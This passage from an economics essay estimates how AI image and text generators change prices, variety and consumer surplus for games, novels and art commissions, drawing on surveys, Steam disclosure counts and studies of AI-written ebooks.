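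This shows what investors expect, and their plans may fail. If EA's rivals make similar savings and spend them on bigger games, EA may have to do the same to keep its players. Tracking EA's prices wouldn't reveal much about the effect of AI, because the company took on the debt and adopted the tools at about the same time, and the two push prices in different directions. A researcher would also have to count what players spend inside the games, where EA earns most of its money, since a publisher can keep a game's purchase price the same and charge more for in-game purchases.

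### The price of a game or a novel

List prices for games have gone up since image generators arrived. The top price for an ordinary new release from a big publisher went from $60 to $70 around 2020, and Nintendo charged $80 for Mario Kart World in June 2025. But American consumer prices rose by almost a quarter over those five years. Since $70 in late 2020 was worth about $87 in June 2025, Mario Kart World cost less after inflation than a $70 game did in 2020.

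A fall in game prices after inflation isn't evidence that publishers passed on savings from image generators. Big publishers had kept the $60 price for about fourteen years before 2020, which was a large cut after inflation, and nobody was generating concept art during those years. Growth in the number of players and in sales inside games is a better explanation. AI may have kept the price of some games from rising further, but list prices can't show whether it did.

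Steam, the largest shop for PC games, may have the data for a better test, because since January 2024 it has asked developers to disclose AI-generated content in their games. A study could follow studios that released one game before 2022 and a similar one afterwards, and compare the change in price at those that adopted the tools with the change at those that didn't. This would be fairer than comparing the prices of games with and without a disclosure, because solo developers with small budgets both charge less and have more reason to generate their art. The study would have to allow for length and quality, because a studio that charges the same for a game with twice as many environments has passed on a benefit that isn't reflected in the price. Disclosures are also an unreliable guide to the use of AI in concept art, because players don't see that art.

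For novels, the expected effect on price is so small that a study would need a very large sample to detect it. In the earlier example, the cheaper cover took at most about 11p off a £10 novel. Suppose the prices of otherwise similar paperbacks have a standard deviation of £2, so that most fall within £2 of the average. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 11p difference, a researcher would need more than 5,000 novels with generated covers and as many without. Book prices have also risen since 2022, as paper, energy and wages became more expensive, and a cheaper cover can offset little of that rise.

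Amazon could probably assemble that many. Since 2023 it has asked authors who use its self-publishing service whether their text, pictures or translations are AI-generated, but it doesn't show readers the answers. It could use those answers to compare the prices an author charged before and after switching to generated covers. It could also check whether the switch led authors to publish books they would otherwise have left unpublished, which is a likelier benefit to readers than 11p.

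### Private commissions

The clearest fall in a price that final consumers pay is still the one on the Chinese site Mihuashi, but the site's averages don't show how far artists cut their prices for the same drawing. Artists' price lists would be a better measure. Many artists who take private commissions post fixed prices, such as one for a head and shoulders, one for a full figure and one for each extra character, and web archives keep old copies of some of these lists. A researcher could follow the same artist's price for the same kind of drawing from 2021 to 2026, and compare it with the artist's price for work that generators can't do, such as painting a model figure by hand. The sample would lean towards artists who stayed in business, who may never have had to cut their prices. Even so, it would show whether fans who still commission artists are paying less, or whether only the fans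 who now generate pictures themselves have saved money.

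## Gains and losses to consumers apart from price

Fans who now generate their own character portraits may have gained a good deal, though the gain would not show up in artists' prices. Consumer surplus, the most a buyer would have paid minus the price, can rise while prices stay the same.

Suppose every novel in a shop costs £10 and a reader buys one a month. The best one she can find is worth £12 to her, so her surplus is £2. Then a small publisher that can now afford a cover releases a novel worth £15 to her, also at £10. Her surplus rises to £5, although the shop's prices haven't changed.

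### Pictures people make for themselves

In February 2026, 24 per cent of American adults said they used chatbots to create or edit images or videos, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). That figure includes people who only make small edits, such as removing a stranger from a photograph, and excludes people who use only Midjourney or other tools that aren't chatbots. Regular use is rarer. Across six countries, 9 per cent of people generated an image in a given week, up from 5 per cent in 2024, according to the Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025).

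Most people who use image generators had probably never hired an artist. Someone who would pay £5 for a picture of her dog as an astronaut, but not the £60 an artist would charge, used to go without. If she can now generate the picture for free, she gains the full £5 of value and no artist loses a commission.

Even a small value per picture could add up. At OpenAI's rate of 4 billion pictures a week, its users make about 208 billion a year. If the average picture is worth one cent to the person who asked for it, the total is about $2 billion a year, and at ten cents it is about $21 billion. But the count includes rejected attempts and pictures that people make for their employers, so the share that benefits private users could be much smaller.

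### Putting a value on free tools

Many people pay nothing for AI tools, so their spending is a poor measure of what the tools are worth to them. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) measured this value by asking roughly 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a payment. Each user was offered one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500.

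The value users place on AI tools varies widely. In an earlier round, according to slides by Avinash Collis, one of the researchers, 56 per cent of users turned down $1 to give up all AI tools for a month, 42 per cent turned down $20 and 12 per cent turned down $400.

The researchers estimate the average value by fitting a curve to these shares and measuring the area under it up to $500. This amounts to averaging every user's lowest acceptable payment, with anything above $500 counted as $500. If four users would accept $2, $10, $40 and $2,000, the average is $138, although three of them would take $40 or less.

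In March 2026 the average value per user was $124.50 a month and the median about $11. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and twelve months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. *What is generative AI worth?*, an update by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, estimates the surplus at $183 billion a year in July 2026. The latest rise came from new users, since the average fell slightly.

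About 12 per cent of respondents refused even $500. They account for roughly $60 of the $124.50 average, nearly half, and their true valuations are unknown. Some may value the tools at thousands of dollars, which would make the estimate too low. Others may have answered carelessly. If a tenth of respondents clicked at random, they would refuse half of all offers whatever the sum, and together contribute $25 to the average.

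The answers are also hypothetical, because nobody had to give anything up. People usually ask more to part with something than they would pay to get it. A student might refuse $100 to go without a chatbot before her exams and still not have $100 to spend on one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably argue that the payment people would accept is the right measure for something they already have, but it gives a higher figure than the most they would pay.

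The bigger problem is that the survey question covers every AI tool at once. About 36 per cent of respondents used the tools for multimedia, which includes pictures. After the researchers allowed for other differences, these users did not value AI detectably more than other respondents did, while people who used it for technical help or to look things up did. People may still value the pictures they make, but this result is a good reason not to attribute much of the $172 billion to image generators. The total also leaves out what illustrators and other workers have lost.

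A better study would ask people to give up only picture-making and pay some of them to do so. *Creative destruction* (2026) describes a real-money experiment in which people use an AI coding agent to improve a simple game, and another participant can pay up to $1 to play the result instead of the original. In this kind of test, the player names the most she would pay, the researchers draw a price at random, and she pays that price only if it is below her figure. She does best to answer truthfully, because naming too much could make her pay more than the game is worth to her and naming too little could make her miss a bargain. The same method would work for birthday cards and portraits of dogs.

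### More products at the same price

Cheaper pictures seldom change the price of a book or game, but they can decide whether somebody makes it. The economists Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz set out the standard model of this in 1977. Each firm sells its own version of a product, customers like variety, and new firms enter until the last one only just covers its one-off costs. Then

price = c × e/(e − 1)

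number of products = B / (e × F)

Here c is the per-copy cost, F the one-off cost of each product, B the total that customers spend, and e the price elasticity of demand for each product. The price doesn't depend on F. If F halves, prices stay the same and the number of products doubles.

Customers gain more from extra products when the products differ more. When e is 4 and customers see the products as fairly distinct, doubling the number is worth as much as a 21 per cent price cut. When e is 10 and the products are close copies, it is worth about as much as a 7 per cent cut. If a large studio spends 3 per cent of its budget on concept art, halving the cost of that art would mean about 1.5 per cent more games, which is worth about as much as a 0.5 per cent price cut when e is 4. If art is half the budget, as it might be for a solo developer, halving its cost would mean a third more games,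 worth about as much as a 9 per cent price cut at the same value of e.

Free entry can also waste money by bringing in too many firms, as Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in 1986. A newcomer counts sales taken from rivals as income, even though those sales add little for anyone else. Suppose a new game costs $100,000 to make and sells for a total of $120,000, of which $90,000 comes from players who would otherwise have bought a similar game. Players gain $30,000 of surplus from having a game that suits them better. Leaving aside per-copy costs, the developer makes $20,000 and rivals lose $90,000, for a combined loss of $40,000. If generated art and other tools cut the cost of making the game to $40,000, the same game produces a combined gain of $20,000.

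The players gain $30,000 in both cases. Studios and their staff pay for the excess entry, so having "too many games" in this sense doesn't undermine the claim that consumers benefit, unless the extra games make good games harder to find or put the studios that make them out of business.

### The lesson from recorded music

Cheap recording and online sales roughly tripled the number of new songs released in the United States between 2000 and 2008. In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) used 2011 digital track sales in 17 countries to estimate what listeners gained. They inferred the cost of releasing a song from the song with the lowest expected revenue that was still worth releasing.

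The gain from more songs depends on whether anyone can tell in advance which ones will succeed. Suppose one song in fifty becomes a hit. If record companies could spot hits perfectly, they would already have released them all, and going from 1,000 songs to 3,000 would add only flops. If they couldn't predict hits at all, the extra 2,000 songs would include about 40. Using imperfect forecasts of success, Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that tripling the number of songs was worth nearly twenty times as much to listeners as it would have been with perfect foresight. Record companies' forecasts are presumably imperfect too.

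The success of games and novels is at least as hard to predict as that of music, so the argument applies to them too. But cheap recording equipment let musicians who could already play release their work. Generators also let people who couldn't draw or write release products, and if their work is worse on average, a smaller share of the extra products will be hits.

### Books: a gain of about 7 per cent

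The closest measurement is of generated text in books, rather than images. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, studied the roughly ten million ebooks that Amazon listed between 2020 and 2025. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 to over 300,000. They ran detection software on previews of about 48,000 books and found AI text in more than 60 per cent of new titles at the 2025 peak, compared with almost none in 2022.

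One study compared AI and human books, using the number of customer ratings to stand in for sales. After allowing for category and date, AI books attracted about 61 per cent fewer ratings than human ones. But so many AI books appeared that the number of moderately popular books still rose. For example, if a tenth of 1,000 books found readers, 100 would succeed, while a twentieth of 3,000 would give 150. The 200 most popular new books in each category and month were no better than before.

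Reimers and Waldfogel then compared the surplus from each year's new books with the surplus from the human-written ones alone. AI books added 7.2 per cent to the surplus in 2025, 3.3 per cent in 2024 and 0.4 per cent in 2023. The 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 per cent, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. Part of the gain comes from price, since AI books in the sample cost $7.93 on average and human-written ones $16.53.

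The percentages apply only to the surplus from new releases. Readers also buy older books, so the gain across all reading is smaller. In the latest revision of *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel describe the gain as modest.

The study is only a parallel case for images. The software analyzed the text, so a human-written novel with a generated cover counted as human. Cheap covers probably also made some of those books possible, but the study would include them in the baseline.

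### Games on Steam

Developers' disclosures on Steam show that games with AI-generated content have multiplied quickly. The first three columns of figures come from the tracking site SteamDB, as reported in GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*, and the last is the difference between the first two.

| Year | New games | Disclosing AI | Share | Without a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
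| 2026, to about 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% | 17,243 |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% | 16,493 |
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% | 16,194 |

Developers released 5,253 games on Steam in November 2026, and 53 per cent carried an AI disclosure, according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026). GaugeDB's separate count, *Steam games with AI disclosures*, gives shares of 41 per cent for 2026 and 20 per cent for 2025.

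Games that disclose AI use account for about nine-tenths of the growth in the number of games since 2024. The number of games without a disclosure has risen slightly, which suggests that most of the AI games are additions. Some would have been made anyway, though, and a disclosure can cover anything from one texture to a whole game. Image generators also don't explain all of the additional games, because developers now use AI to write code as well.

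For *Three years of AI on Steam*, the blogger fragwyz checked 53,597 games released up to July 2026 and read some of their disclosures. Among AI games that had flopped, 72 per cent mentioned generated art, against 57 per cent of the successful ones, which more often used AI for voices and translation. Compared with games released in the same month, AI games were only 55 per cent as likely to reach 100 reviews, or roughly 3,000 sales, and that ratio hadn't improved in two years.

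About 138 of some 9,400 Steam games that disclosed using AI had passed 1,000 reviews. AI added at most that many popular games, since the 138 include big-budget titles such as NBA 2K27 that would certainly exist without it. Nobody seems to have calculated players' surplus from the rest, though review counts would make it possible to use the method that Reimers and Waldfogel applied to books.

### Better pictures for the same money

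Buyers can also gain if firms spend their savings on improving the product. In the earlier example, a publisher saved £432 on a cover. It could use £350 of that to commission two chapter drawings at £175 each. Readers would get three pictures instead of one for the same £10. The publisher would earn £8 on each extra copy sold, so the drawings would need to bring in 44 more buyers to cover their cost.

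But if the drawings bring in 44 buyers, they were already worth commissioning before the cover got cheaper. The saving on the cover changes the decision only if the publisher was short of cash. A fall in the price of the drawings themselves matters more. At £175 a drawing, the publisher has to sell 22 extra copies to cover the cost of each one. At £40 it has to sell only five, so it would start to put pictures in books that never had any.

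Pictures made with AI may be worse. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, ran an experiment with professional illustrators and found that AI speeds up the start of a job but makes further effort less rewarding. A significant number of the illustrators chose to save time and accept a poorer final picture. In a hypothetical case, a drawing made by hand might score 40 out of 100 after two hours and 90 after eight, while one made with a generator scores 70 after one hour and only 75 after eight. An illustrator who used to work for eight hours would sensibly stop after one, and the client would get a 70 instead of a 90. That could suit a client who pays for one hour of work, but not one who still pays for eight.

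### Time spent searching

When buyers can't judge a product in advance, they buy some things they regret and pass over others they would have enjoyed. Reimers, Riedl and Waldfogel (2025) count both as lost surplus in *The welfare cost of imperfect consumer information*. A large increase in new products can add to both losses, and Reimers and Waldfogel's 7 per cent figure doesn't account for this. They assume that readers can compare every book without effort, so in their model an extra book never makes anyone worse off.

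Very little searching would cancel the gain. If a reader gets £5 of surplus from a new book, 7.2 per cent of that is 36p, which is worth less than two minutes per book to someone who values her time at £12 an hour.

Ratings help consumers choose, and AI books get lower ones, averaging 4.22 stars against 4.46 for human books. Most unwanted products are also easy to miss. Alinea Analytics, a market research firm, counted 11,127 games, demos and add-ons released on Steam in November 2026, of which 83 per cent never had more than ten people playing at once. That figure covers every release, not only those that used AI (Kicevski 2026, *Steam AI Disclosures More Than Quintupled Since 2024*). Players lose no time on games they never see, but they may also miss a good game by an unknown developer.

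Players have already lost a festival of free demos because of the volume of games. Valve, which owns Steam, cancelled the February 2027 edition of Next Fest after the rise in submissions delayed its reviews, though it didn't mention AI.

### Pictures without labels

A buyer who cares how a picture was made also needs to be able to find out. Suppose a fan would pay £170 for a portrait by an artist but only £40 for a generated one. If she pays £150 for a portrait that the artist secretly generated, she thinks she has gained £20, but by her own valuation she has lost £110. If she was paying partly for the artist's effort, it is hard to accept, as some people would, that she loses nothing if she never finds out.

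Honest artists lose as well. If the fan can't tell hand-drawn portraits from generated ones, she will pay only what a portrait is worth to her on average. Once she suspects that more than about 15 per cent of portraits are secretly generated, that value falls below £150 and she stops buying, even from artists who draw by hand. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market in 1970.

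Labels could prevent this if sellers used them reliably. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that, across nine countries, an average of 24 per cent of people had seen a label in the past week marking something as AI-made. Such a survey can't measure how much unlabelled AI material they saw. Steam's revised disclosure form focuses on what players see and hear, according to PCGamesN's *Valve's new Steam AI disclosure cares about what you actually see*, so it won't help a player who objects to generated concept art. The experiments with labelled news pictures suggest that many buyers don't mind AI images, and missing labels do those buyers little harm.

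### Work that nobody makes

If artists give up or never start, consumers will eventually have fewer new pictures made by people to choose from. Artists on Pixiv and on the stock site studied by Goldberg and Lam cut their output. For books, however, Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were already publishing before ChatGPT have released more since 2023, and that the number of human-written books has held steady.

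Publishing more books doesn't necessarily raise authors' income. Krass, writing for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, summarises another study of AI-written books, which concluded that AI was "displacing revenue and top ranks through sheer volume of books alone". Both studies could be right if authors are publishing more and earning less per book. Human work might then fall later, when some authors decide that writing no longer pays.

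Surveys can't measure what consumers lose when art is never made. Researchers can ask people how much money they would accept to give up a chatbot, but not how much they would have paid for a comic that nobody drew. The loss might be small if enough people keep drawing for pleasure.

### Private users and firms

People who never commissioned art have gained without anyone losing a fee. Firms that used to commission art save far more on each picture, but an artist can lose more than the firm saves. The table uses the invented examples from earlier.

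| Who uses the picture | Before | Now | User's gain | Artist's lost fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog owner who would pay £5 | No picture | Generates one | £5 | None |
| Fan who pays £150 for a portrait worth £170 to her | £20 surplus | Generates one worth £40 | £20 | £150 |
| Publisher with a £700 cover | £700 cost | £268, including £175 for repairs | £432 | £525 |

An artist who loses a fee also gets her time back. If the fan's artist would have drawn the portrait for as little as £100, she and the fan together gained £70 from the commission, compared with only £40 from the generated picture. The fan is better off switching, but the two together are £30 worse off unless the artist fills the time with work that pays more than her minimum. The publisher's readers get nothing from its £432 unless it publishes more or better books.

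The dog owner's gain is the easiest to defend, but nobody has counted the people in her position. A survey could ask people who generate pictures whether they had ever paid an artist, and what they would have done this time without the software.
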